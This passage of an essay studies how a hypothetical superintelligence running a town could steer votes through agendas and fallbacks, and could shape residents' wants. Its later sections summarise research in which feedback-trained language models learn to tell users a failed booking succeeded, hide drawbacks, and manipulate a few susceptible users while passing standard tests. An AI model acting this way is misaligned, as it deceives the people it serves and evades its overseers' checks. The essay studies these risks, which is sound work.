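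But from any starting point, the setter can reach any plan closer to the centre in two votes or fewer, even if voters think ahead. This is less alarming than unlimited control, but a superintelligence with moderate aims could still choose quite freely which moderate plan the town gets.

The town can also adopt a rule, described by Miller, that lets each proposal change only one thing, such as the amount of building or the amount of spending. The votes then settle at the median position on each issue, because no single change from there can win a majority. Someone still has to decide what counts as one issue, and dividing the issues differently changes the result.

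Another common rule in British and American legislatures is that the existing arrangement enters the voting last. The final plan must then beat it directly, so a long chain of votes gains the setter nothing. According to Feld and colleagues, the setter can do no better than offer its favourite among the plans that beat the existing arrangement. But some of these results depend on a narrow view of procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that theorists had usually considered only one type of agenda, while committees and the US Congress often use others. A setter that can use every type allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice has more influence, even over strategic voters.

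### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can have power without a voting cycle. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study a setter that makes one proposal for an amount of money. Voters can accept the proposal or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback takes effect.

Suppose the town is voting on its bus budget, in millions of dollars. The median voter wants 5, the fallback is 2, and everyone dislikes overspending and underspending by the same amount equally. The fallback is 3 less than the median voter wants, so she will accept up to 3 more than she wants. Any proposal from 2 to 8 passes, assuming she votes yes when she is indifferent. A superintelligence that wants 9 proposes 8 and gets it. If other people could make proposals too, somebody would propose 5, which would beat any other budget.

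With a median of m and a lower fallback of q, the most the setter can get is

2m − q

A lower fallback leads to a larger final budget. With a fallback of 4 million the setter gets 6 million, and with a fallback of 1 million it gets 9 million, which is all it wants. Between these two points, each million cut from the fallback adds a million to the final budget.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law normally fixes the fallback and that the setter can't change it. The superintelligence can, because the conditions it sets include what happens if nobody chooses. By lowering the fallback from 2 to 1, it can raise the result from 8 to 9. It could also set the fallback at 9 and propose nothing. A majority would like to spend less, but only the superintelligence can make proposals. Controlling both the menu and the conditions therefore gives it more power than controlling the menu alone.

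The first method leaves a record that looks much better. The town would have voted for 9, and the superintelligence could truthfully report that a majority had approved its budget. It also would not have threatened anyone. Romer and Rosenthal describe the setter as using the fallback as a threat, but the superintelligence would only have to let the rule take effect.

Requiring a powerful system to get consent for everything may limit it less than people hope. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off when the setter can raise some taxes without asking them. If every dollar needs approval, a no vote may mean no buses at all, and people will accept a very large budget to avoid that. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about proposals in the 1970s to review US government programmes from zero every few years. Members of Congress might have approved more than they wanted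 to keep an important programme's budget from falling to zero.

### School budgets in Oregon and New York

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model on Oregon's school districts. Each district had a fallback amount it could raise without a vote, based on a figure from 1916 that grew by 6 percent a year. Anything more needed the voters' approval. These figures varied widely, and in many districts the fallback was zero. If the setter model is right, districts with a low fallback should spend more than similar districts with a high one, whereas the fallback shouldn't affect spending if voters simply get what the median voter wants.

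Later research broadly supports the model, but more for large districts than for small ones. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large districts used low fallback budgets to get more spending than the median voter wanted. In Romer, Rosenthal and Munley's study of 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year, large districts behaved more as if they were trying to get the biggest possible budget, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps school boards in small places find it harder to ignore their neighbours, though large and small districts usually differ in many other ways too.

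The most direct evidence comes from a change in Oregon's law. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed that a district whose proposal failed could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, even though the boards still wrote the proposals. For the riverside town, this suggests that taking control of the fallback away from the superintelligence would help a good deal, even if it still drafted every plan.

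### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a more personal reason to study agendas. Their large flying club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they had both preferences about the planes and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

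The members could not vote separately on each of several hundred fleets in one evening, so they had to answer a series of narrower questions, each of which ruled out some of the fleets. The order of the questions matters. Someone who wants a small fleet with one large plane, for example, may vote differently on the number of planes if the types are already settled. Plott and Levine also tested agendas on laboratory committees, where they knew what each participant wanted because they paid them different amounts for different outcomes. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that it seems possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

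In more recent experiments, described in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob gave the designer other tools: subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The designer could use them to steer the group towards a preferred decision, yet the participants thought the procedure was fair. Game theory predicted the results accurately. So a lack of complaints in the riverside town would be poor evidence that nobody was steering it.

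### What better predictions are worth

All these setters need to know what voters want. McKelvey's theorem assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences, and Feld and colleagues point out that a setter who knew less would face tighter limits. A setter would also face tighter limits if voters didn't bother to support a plan they only barely prefer.

The bus budget shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose the fallback is $2 million a year, and the setter thinks the median voter is equally likely to want $4 million or $5 million. If she wants 4, the highest budget she will accept is 6. If she wants 5, it is 8. A setter that proposes 8 has an even chance of getting 8 or falling back to 2, which averages 5. Proposing 6 is better for the setter because it always passes. But a setter that knows which kind of voter it faces gets 6 half the time and 8 half the time, an average of 7.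 So uncertainty lowers the setter's budget by an average of $1 million a year. It also protects the voters from the budget of 8, until the setter becomes good enough at predicting what the median voter wants.

Human setters can learn by trial and error. An Oregon school board whose budget was voted down could hold another vote on a smaller one. A superintelligence that knew the residents well could get the largest budget they would accept on its first attempt. The residents would then never see a larger proposal defeated, which might have warned them how much the superintelligence wanted.

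Better prediction doesn't remove every limit on the superintelligence's control over the result. If a majority firmly prefers one plan and that plan is on the ballot, knowing this doesn't help the superintelligence defeat it. Voters can also organise, and the right to add amendments would help them, since in the bus example a single resident could propose 5.

### One person is harder to steer

A single person with settled preferences does not cycle among options. Suppose the woman who wants the flood meadow ranks it above the park, the park above the boatyard, and the boatyard above housing. If she alone decides, she will choose the meadow whatever order the plans come in. To get her to choose housing, the superintelligence must leave out everything she likes better, or change what happens if she refuses. The bus example works as well with one voter as with a town, because a bad enough fallback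 will make a voter who wants 5 accept 8.

So three groups with perfectly consistent preferences can together be easier to steer by the order of votes than any one of their members. Real people aren't always consistent. The cafeteria customers responded to the order of the dishes, and the employees with retirement plans responded to the default. Someone with fully settled preferences would do neither, at least when opting out takes almost no effort. People's preferences may also change over time, perhaps because of the menus.

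### The Habermas Machine

A small-scale system already exists in which AI writes drafts and people judge them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement.

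A small group receives a political question, and each member writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements meant to express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms. The system then drafts and selects again, using both the original opinions and the criticisms.

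The experiments involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. The successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

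These results show that people like the drafts, but they don't measure how much freedom the drafter had. The system writes all the candidate statements and picks one by simulating the group's vote before the real people see the result. Different statements might have won the same group's approval, just as every bus budget from 2 to 8 could pass. The Habermas Machine's designers trained it to find statements that participants would endorse, so it had no obvious reason to favour one acceptable statement over another. A superintelligence with its own aims might have such a reason. Researchers could measure the drafter's freedom by asking the system for the most left-wing and the most right-wing statements that a group would still accept, and checking how far apart they are.

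The statements would also matter more if they decided anything. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argue that systems of this kind can help people discover where they might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. They stress that people's preferences depend partly on the setting in which they are asked. The Habermas Machine experiments are consistent with that concern, since participants often moved towards a shared position during the process. They may have learned from one another's arguments, but they saw those arguments only through the machine's summary.

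## Can power work by shaping what people want?

The mathematics of agenda control takes people's preferences as given. The families want a park, the boat owners want a boatyard, and the agenda setter plans around those preferences. But in the riverside town the superintelligence also runs the schools and the news service, so it may have helped shape them.

### Power without a grievance

In 1974 Lukes pointed out that Bachrach and Baratz's own list of ways to get people to comply includes manipulation and authority, neither of which has to involve conflict. He thought they had made the same mistake as the pluralists. Their methods could detect power only where people disagreed, so they concluded that power exists only there.

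Lukes suggested that getting people to have the desires you want them to have may be the "supreme exercise of power", because then the conflict never arises.

Lukes also asked what counts as a grievance. It could be an explicit demand, a grumble about daily life or a vague unease. People may have none of these because they can't imagine any other arrangement, think the present one is natural or believe God ordained it. A researcher who assumes that people without grievances genuinely agree has ruled out manufactured agreement by definition.

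The argument seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it only shows that a contented town may be under somebody's power.

Lukes named some ordinary ways to shape what people want, including control of information, the mass media, and socialization, the process by which people learn the values and habits of their society. He pointed out that Dahl had described several of these in New Haven without treating them as power. Dahl wrote that people generally believed the town's early patricians had a right to govern, that modern leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them, and that schools had indoctrinated almost every adult to some degree.

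In *Lukes on power*, Little complains that Lukes says very little about how power shapes what people want, or about which institutions let one group shape the wants of another. Lukes goes somewhat further in his 2005 chapters. He quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who rejected the idea that a culture carries on by inertia. Moore argued that people have to teach it to each generation, and the methods he listed include newspapers, bribes and concentration camps.

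### What a researcher has to show

A researcher who claims that power has shaped people's wants has to show a relevant counterfactual (what they would otherwise have wanted) and a mechanism. A claim that power has kept people quiet requires the same two things.

Lukes quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people at the bottom might not rebel. They may be rebelling where nobody sees it, or getting enough in return to put up with their position. They may care more about something else, such as the esteem of their neighbours. Resistance may demand too much of them, or force may hold them down. Only one item, that people fail to recognise their own interests, is about the third dimension, and the others are rival explanations. The last item is "all of the above", and Lukes agrees with it.

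Lukes accepts two kinds of evidence for the counterfactual. One is how people behave when power over them weakens. He takes an example from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that a church keeps its followers by constantly repeating its teaching. Gramsci noted that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. Lukes also cites how Czechs reacted when their government relaxed its controls in 1968.

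The other kind comes from normal times, when people get a chance to escape a low position. In the Indian caste system, which might look like a hierarchy everyone accepts, the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes often rose within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, although this was forbidden in theory. Lukes admits that people who rise within a hierarchy may well approve of hierarchy. He thinks the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism are more telling, because these religions preached equality.

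Lukes says that such evidence can never be conclusive. He also doesn't quite face the difficulty that people who leave at the first opportunity may have wanted to leave all along. In that case they had a covert grievance, which the second dimension covers. To show that power had shaped their wants, a researcher would have to find that they really had approved of their position and changed their minds once the power weakened.

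A later example in Lukes comes closer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members had once thought traditions of deference were good but soon changed their minds. But the groups may themselves have put some pressure on their members, and Lukes says a researcher would have to rule this out.

### A mining valley in Appalachia

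The fullest attempt to meet both requirements is the political sociologist John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980), which examined the Clear Fork Valley in the coal country of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British company and its absentee owners had dominated the valley for decades. The valley was rich in coal and land, but many of its people were out of work, poorly schooled and malnourished, and mining killed, maimed or sickened many of them. Union struggles in the region were often violent, and in 1969 Jock Yablonski, who was trying to reform the miners' union, was murdered. Yet people in the valley mostly went along with things as they were.

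Gaventa wanted to know why he found so little sign of an uprising in a place where one would expect it. He followed the valley from the company's arrival, through the rise and defeat of a protest movement between 1929 and 1933, to local elections and the attempts to reform the union. This let him study the usual order both when it was secure and when it was in trouble.

According to *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of unsigned study notes on Knowt, his mechanism begins with ordinary defeats. People who keep losing come to expect defeat and stop trying. The winners can then spend their time and money on keeping challengers out. Eventually, the losers may become fatalistic, think less of themselves, or adopt the winners' view of how things should be. So the first two dimensions of power can produce the third.

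The notes also describe how Gaventa proposed to check such a claim. A researcher should find out how the apparent agreement arose, watch what people do when power weakens or outsiders offer help, and compare them with equally deprived people under a different power. If she can't show either how power produced the agreement or that people would have disagreed without it, she should conclude that the agreement may be genuine. This is a good answer to Wolfinger's complaint that nothing could count against claims about hidden power. A reader of Little's blog post replied that Gaventa had supplied the sociology that Little found missing in Lukes.

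In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) returned to the study for a conference and described what had happened since. Activist researchers documented unequal land ownership in the region, and two large community organisations grew out of that work, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky. Both began with small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. If facts about land ownership helped start a movement, the lack of those facts had probably helped keep people quiet. But people may have resented the companies all along and needed only evidence and allies.

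Some later historians doubt that coal companies had so much influence over what people thought. *Now Mining Coal is for the Big Boys* (Engel, 2015), an undergraduate thesis on coal towns in Virginia, summarises their work. One of these historians, Crandall Shifflett, used oral histories to argue that mountain farmers were generally willing to exchange a failing farm for a steady wage, and knew how limited their choices were. Engel's own interviewees remembered their company towns fondly. Their memories don't show which view is right, because people would remember a town fondly whether the company had treated them well or had taught them to expect very little.

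### Sour grapes

People can adjust their wants without anyone teaching them to. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain what he called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. Adapting to circumstances is often sensible, and Stoics and Buddhists do it deliberately. Elster was interested in cases where the change happens without the person's knowledge or control.

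Lukes takes a possible example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Asked only about indifferent health, 45.6 percent of the widowers said yes and none of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had quietly come to accept deprivation. But some may have thought it improper to complain to a stranger, and a woman who kept her troubles to herself would have given the same answer as one who felt well.

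John Stuart Mill explained more fully how such acceptance comes about. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lukes quotes at length, he wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and used the whole of education to produce one. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. A wife also depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure, and for access to most of the things people strive for. In these circumstances, Mill thought, it would be a miracle if girls did not grow up making attractiveness to men their chief aim.

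Mill's explanation combines what women learned with what they could get, and the second part applies to the riverside town. Suppose the flood meadow has been missing from the ballot for twenty years. The woman who wanted it may now say that meadows are boggy and full of midges, even if the superintelligence never taught her this. By keeping the meadow off the ballot, it gave her a reason to stop wanting it, so control over the options can gradually become power over what people want.

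### Do people see through it?

James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasants, thought this kind of power was rare. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished two versions of the theory he was attacking. In the "thick" version, people at the bottom come to believe in the values that justify their position, while in the "thin" version they only think their position is natural and inevitable. Scott argued that the evidence from slavery, serfdom and untouchability supports neither.

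Scott argued that most slaves and serfs were acting when they showed their masters respect, because it was dangerous not to. Among themselves they expressed different views, in songs, jokes, rumours and secret religious meetings. Scott opened his book with an Ethiopian proverb in which a great lord passes and the wise peasant "bows deeply and silently farts". He also pointed out that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful about it.

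Lukes replied that Scott had shown only that pretence is common, and asked about all the unwise peasants. When the only evidence is that people comply, Scott presumes they do so for tactical reasons. A person may also pretend about some things and believe others, and someone who pretends for long enough may come to believe what they were pretending.

Gaventa accepted more of Scott's criticism. He called it one of the most useful his book had received, and agreed that by asking why people were quiet he risked underestimating their resistance. But he thought researchers who start from Scott's question may make too much of small local actions and not ask whether these add up to larger change. He wanted researchers to ask both Scott's question and his own.

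Lukes's best reply is that Scott's evidence came mostly from societies ruled by open force. Scott himself thought force makes willing obedience less likely. A slave who obeys because of the whip already knows why he obeys, so he doesn't need to persuade himself that his master is right. Lukes doesn't think this is obviously true. But if it is true, the residents of the riverside town should be easier to win over than Scott's slaves, because the superintelligence never threatens them. They would need another reason for going along with it, and the easiest one to find is that they agree with it.

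Scott also allowed exceptions. He thought people might come to accept a low position if they had some prospect of rising out of it, or if they had nowhere to talk freely. The residents can still talk freely in their kitchens, but if most of their conversation moved to services that the superintelligence runs, they would be closer to the second exception.

So Scott's objection is much weaker against the superintelligence than against Gaventa's coal companies. But Gaventa's mechanism is also weaker in the superintelligence's case, because it starts with defeats that nobody in the town has suffered. Most of the evidence about shaped wants comes from people who were poor, frightened or both, so it may not show how wants form among comfortable people who have never lost to anybody.

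### Can anyone produce wants on purpose?

Elster raised a different objection to Lukes. He accepted that people adapt their wants, but thought it implausible that rulers cause this. If Lukes meant only that resignation among the ruled benefits rulers, that doesn't explain how people become resigned, unless the benefit feeds back to sustain the resignation. If Lukes meant that rulers produce resignation deliberately, Elster thought they would fail. He classed resignation among the states that are "essentially by-products", which nobody can bring about on purpose because the attempt gets in the way.

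Falling asleep is a familiar example of this, since trying hard to sleep tends to keep a person awake. Lukes replied that he saw no reason why resignation, or a belief in conforming, should be like that. He added that power can shape wants without anyone intending it, and that the feedback Elster asked for may sometimes exist.

The example of sleep also suggests a reply that Lukes doesn't give. Although a person can't force himself to sleep, a mother can rock a baby to sleep. The attempt defeats itself when people are trying to change themselves, or when they notice someone else trying to change them. People often resist propaganda because they notice the attempt. Elster is left with a practical point, that rulers seldom know enough about how wants form to produce them, or to do it without people noticing.

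That was reasonable to say about human rulers, but it is a poor defence against a superintelligence, which by assumption predicts far better than any human. It could estimate what children would come to like under several school programmes, each ordinary enough that no parent would object. It could also use sour grapes, people's tendency to stop wanting what they can't have, without planting any beliefs. Elster thought of this as something minds do by themselves, but whoever decides what people can have can also decide when it starts.

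The superintelligence might supply Elster's feedback even without planning what people should want. If it kept whichever school programmes were followed by ballots that passed easily, the programmes that made people easy to please would survive.

Lukes thinks a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies, by contrast, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, the better an agent can predict the effects of its actions, the less often it can plead ignorance, and a superintelligence that set a school programme could rarely do so.

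Lukes accepts that, outside fictional dystopias, power over wants is never more than partly effective, because people have ideas of their own. That may well remain true of a superintelligence, but it doesn't need to win over everybody in a town that votes. Suppose 1,001 residents choose between the park and the meadow, each deciding independently. After one school programme, each has a 45 percent chance of preferring the park, and after another, a 55 percent chance. On Dahl's measure, the superintelligence's power over a single resident through its choice of programme is only 0.1. But the park will almost certainly lose after the first programme and win after the second, so the superintelligence's power over the town's decision is more than 0.99.

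### When the reasons are good

Suppose instead that the superintelligence gives the residents good reasons for wanting a park, and they change their minds. In 1974 Lukes asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power, and was inclined to answer both yes and no. It is power in that the persuader causes people to think something they would not otherwise have thought. But people accept the reasons for themselves, so they seem to have changed their minds because of the reasons, which the persuader only passed on. Lukes suspected a basic contradiction between causation and autonomy, and saw no way to resolve it.

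Persuasion looks more like power the more freely the persuader can choose the conclusion. Suppose an engineer convinces the residents that a boatyard would flood, and could not have convinced them if it were going to stay dry. Their conclusion depends on whether the boatyard would flood. A superintelligence might be able to make an equally convincing case for the boatyard or for the park, using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include. The residents' conclusion would then depend on which plan the superintelligence favoured, even though they had weighed every argument carefully.

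As with the town's budget, researchers could test this by having copies of the superintelligence argue for different plans, each to a similar group of residents. If every group still chose the park, the reasons for it would probably explain the choice. If each group chose whatever its copy had argued for, the copies would have a great deal of power over them. Residents who heard both sides would be harder to lead in this way.

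### Ordinary upbringing

Now suppose a generation has grown up in the riverside town. Their school took them to parks every spring and mentioned flood meadows only in lessons about floods. The news service covered the opening of every playground. At eighteen they get a ballot with every plan on it, including the meadow, and four out of five vote for the park. Nobody has misled them or left anything out, and none of them has a grievance.

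All children learn to like some of what they grow up with. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that people generally like the foods they ate as children. Taylor thought that calling this domination by our culture would make the word useless. For him, an influence is domination only if it goes against some desire, purpose or interest of the person it changes, and Lukes uses the word similarly. But since 2005 Lukes has held that power over people includes more than domination and may serve their interests. So a researcher can ask whether the superintelligence has power over the residents' tastes without first settling whether parks are good for them.

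She would first have to show that the residents would have wanted something else under different conditions that the superintelligence could have set. That isn't enough, because the same is true of Taylor's foods. She would also have to trace the difference to the schools and the news service, and not to the residents' grandparents or a run of hot summers.

The difference between power and mere upbringing seems to me to be whether the result follows somebody's aims. If the superintelligence had wanted the residents to love meadows, would it have set other conditions, and would they now love meadows? This question doesn't apply to a culture, which has no aims, but it does apply to parents, who plainly have power over their children. Parents in a town want different things, though, and their children meet one another, whereas a single superintelligence sets the schooling for every child.

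The researcher could start with Gaventa's checks. She could look at people who moved to the town at fifteen, or at a nearby town where teachers plan their own lessons. The residents could run the schools for some years, and she could see whether tastes changed. She could also offer families places at a different school and see who takes them. The superintelligence's records might be better evidence than any of these. If it forecast the vote under several school programmes before choosing one, those forecasts estimate how residents would have voted under a different programme, provided it recorded them honestly.

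Lukes reports two objections from Ted Benton, an early critic, that apply to comparisons like these. The first is that nobody can be sure that enough of the power has gone, or that some third party hasn't started to shape people's wants instead. The teachers in the nearby town, for example, might pass on their own opinions about parks. Benton also doubted that it makes sense to ask what the same person would have wanted after a completely different upbringing. That is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know what a particular resident really wants, but it matters less here, because a researcher who compares two groups of children doesn't have to know what any one of them would have become.

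If the young people in the nearby town also vote four to one for parks, and nothing else the researcher tries makes any difference, she should follow Gaventa's rule and accept that the agreement may be genuine. If most of those young people want meadows, and the superintelligence had forecast both results, it has exercised power over its own residents by shaping what they want. If it ran the schools in every town, she would have no town to use for comparison, and its forecasts might be her only evidence.

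## Would an AI that aims to satisfy people change what they want, and do present systems do so?

A superintelligence that aims only to satisfy the residents could reshape their tastes even if it had no opinion about parks or meadows. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so it may do better by changing what people want than by giving them what they want now.

### Why changing people can pay

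Suppose the woman who wants a flood meadow gets one, but the riverbank is too dry for a good one. Each year she rates it 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 5 over ten years. The superintelligence could instead spend the first year getting her to like parks, which it builds very well. She hates that year and rates it 0, but she rates each of the next nine at 0.9, for a total of 8.1. A superintelligence that tries to maximize the total of her ratings as she gives them will therefore change her tastes, even though by her original tastes the park was worth only 0.3 a year, or 2.7 in all.

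Over two years, the change yields 0.9, against 1.0 for leaving her alone, but over three years it yields 1.8 against 1.5. Over ten years, the superintelligence could make her miserable for the first four and still achieve a higher total, 5.4 against 5.0.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a similar case in which an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the AI maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more rounds, its best plan is to convert him, even though he originally never wanted to see conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to scoring this way.

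They also prove a more general result for a simple model in which the AI can make one permanent change to a person. If the person's average satisfaction after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, every best-scoring plan includes the change, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. This holds even if nobody intends the person to change.

One remedy is to make the AI plan less far ahead. A superintelligence that looked only two years ahead would leave the woman alone, but Carroll and colleagues point out that planning over a short period creates its own problems. Clickbait gets people to click today but makes them trust the service less tomorrow, and a system that counts only today's clicks will keep serving it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

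A superintelligence that could build her an excellent meadow would have no incentive to change what she wants. A more capable system may therefore have less reason to change the wants of any one person. But a town has only one riverbank, and the families, renters and boat owners each want something different there, so no amount of skill will give them all their first choice unless their wants change. If the system got them all to want the park, everyone could be satisfied. A superintelligence that aimed only at satisfaction would therefore have a reason to prevent disagreement from arising, which Lukes thought might be the supreme exercise of power.

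### Whose ratings should count?

The trouble in these examples comes from basing each rating on what a person wants at the time. The designers could use other wants instead. The table's middle columns give the woman's ten-year total if the superintelligence leaves her alone and if it changes her.

| Wants that count | Left alone | Changed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 5 | 2.7 | The AI may hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
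| Those she has at the time | 5 | 8.1 | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | 5 | 8.1 or more | The person it has changed gets to judge the change |
| Those she would have on reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Somebody must decide what counts as good reflection |

Counting her original wants protects her here, but it would be a poor general rule. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI first learned what he wanted, it would keep him believing in them, and pull him back if he began to doubt. Original wants can even give the AI a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and, when he hates it, keep him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

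Counting the wants a person has at the end gives the AI even more freedom. The AI would then benefit from converting Bob even if there were only one round, because the converted Bob would judge that round too. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters them or hides something may score well.

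What she would want after careful reflection sounds like a better standard, but somebody has to choose the standard, and that is a moral choice. Carroll and colleagues include Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for AI among standards of this kind. He proposed, roughly, that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The residents would also have trouble checking the superintelligence's answer, because it would be much better than anyone else at predicting what she would conclude.

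Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person, before and after any change in their preferences, would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rule permits no action. In the riverside town, it is hard to define "doing nothing", because leaving the ballot unchanged is also a choice.

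Good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. A child who hates learning to read for a year and then loves books could have exactly the same ratings as the woman: 0 for the first year, 0.9 for each year after it, and 0.3 by her original tastes. Yet most people would be glad that somebody taught her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

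Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should limit an AI's influence on what people want and stop looking for a rule that removes it. They propose five limits. An AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, or add to factual errors that shape what she wants. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences. She should be able to look back and endorse the result, and when the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

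Their limit on change compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline. The gap at any moment must stay below a maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. If the budget is 3, the superintelligence could not raise her rating of parks from 0.3 to 0.9 for nine years, because the yearly gaps would sum to 5.4. But it could raise the rating to 0.6 for ten years, and she would then prefer the park to the meadow, which she rates at 0.5.

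Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the budget or the baseline. They suggest that the baseline for a tutoring system might be what a human tutor would have done. They admit that comparing with no intervention works badly where people's existing wants reflect addiction or discrimination. Their test of looking back relies on the preferences a person ends up with, so the other limits have to stop the AI from manufacturing that person's approval. They expect designers and institutions to decide how an AI presents options, and the AI to decide what to do within that structure, but in the riverside town the superintelligence decides both.

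Most of this work considers one AI and one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations, whose members differ and are connected to one another. A limit on how much an AI changes each person could still allow too large an effect on the group because, as Lazar notes in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), small effects on many voters can decide a close vote.

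### Do systems learn to do it?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would discover such an incentive by itself. The researchers had a small, safety-trained model talk with users simulated by other language models. These users gave each conversation a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings.

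Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved of it. When it failed to book a ticket, it learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In the setting closest to the woman's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

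In one version, only 2 percent of users responded well to this kind of treatment. The model learned to recognise them from information about their character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

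The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the team looked for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

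A company that trained directly on those ratings would reward such conversations. But companies usually train on a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a reply, and Sharma and colleagues tested one. On 360 prompts written to elicit such replies from Claude, choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did little to make such replies more or less common. This is a better result than the raw ratings would suggest.

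### What people hand over

To find out how common these conversations are, Sharma and colleagues used language models to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300, and the other severe risks were rarer. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

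They also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and most of these users kept believing them. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways they came to regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then said things like "it wasn't me". These users had plainly noticed that something was wrong, unlike most of those who had adopted false beliefs.

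Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's values had clearly changed, but their method was very unlikely to detect one. They examined single conversations, so a user whose values had changed would have had to notice the change and mention it before the conversation ended. The third dimension of power is the hardest to see for the same reason.

The distortion also seldom began with Claude. Usually a user asked Claude to confirm an existing belief, Claude agreed too readily, and the user built on the answer. This can do real damage, but it reinforces beliefs the user already leaned toward. A superintelligence that wanted a town to love parks would need to give people a preference they were not already inclined toward.

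### How far can a chatbot move someone?

Persuasion experiments test this more directly. They also provide the relevant counterfactual Lukes asked for, because a randomly chosen control group shows what people would have thought without the persuasion.

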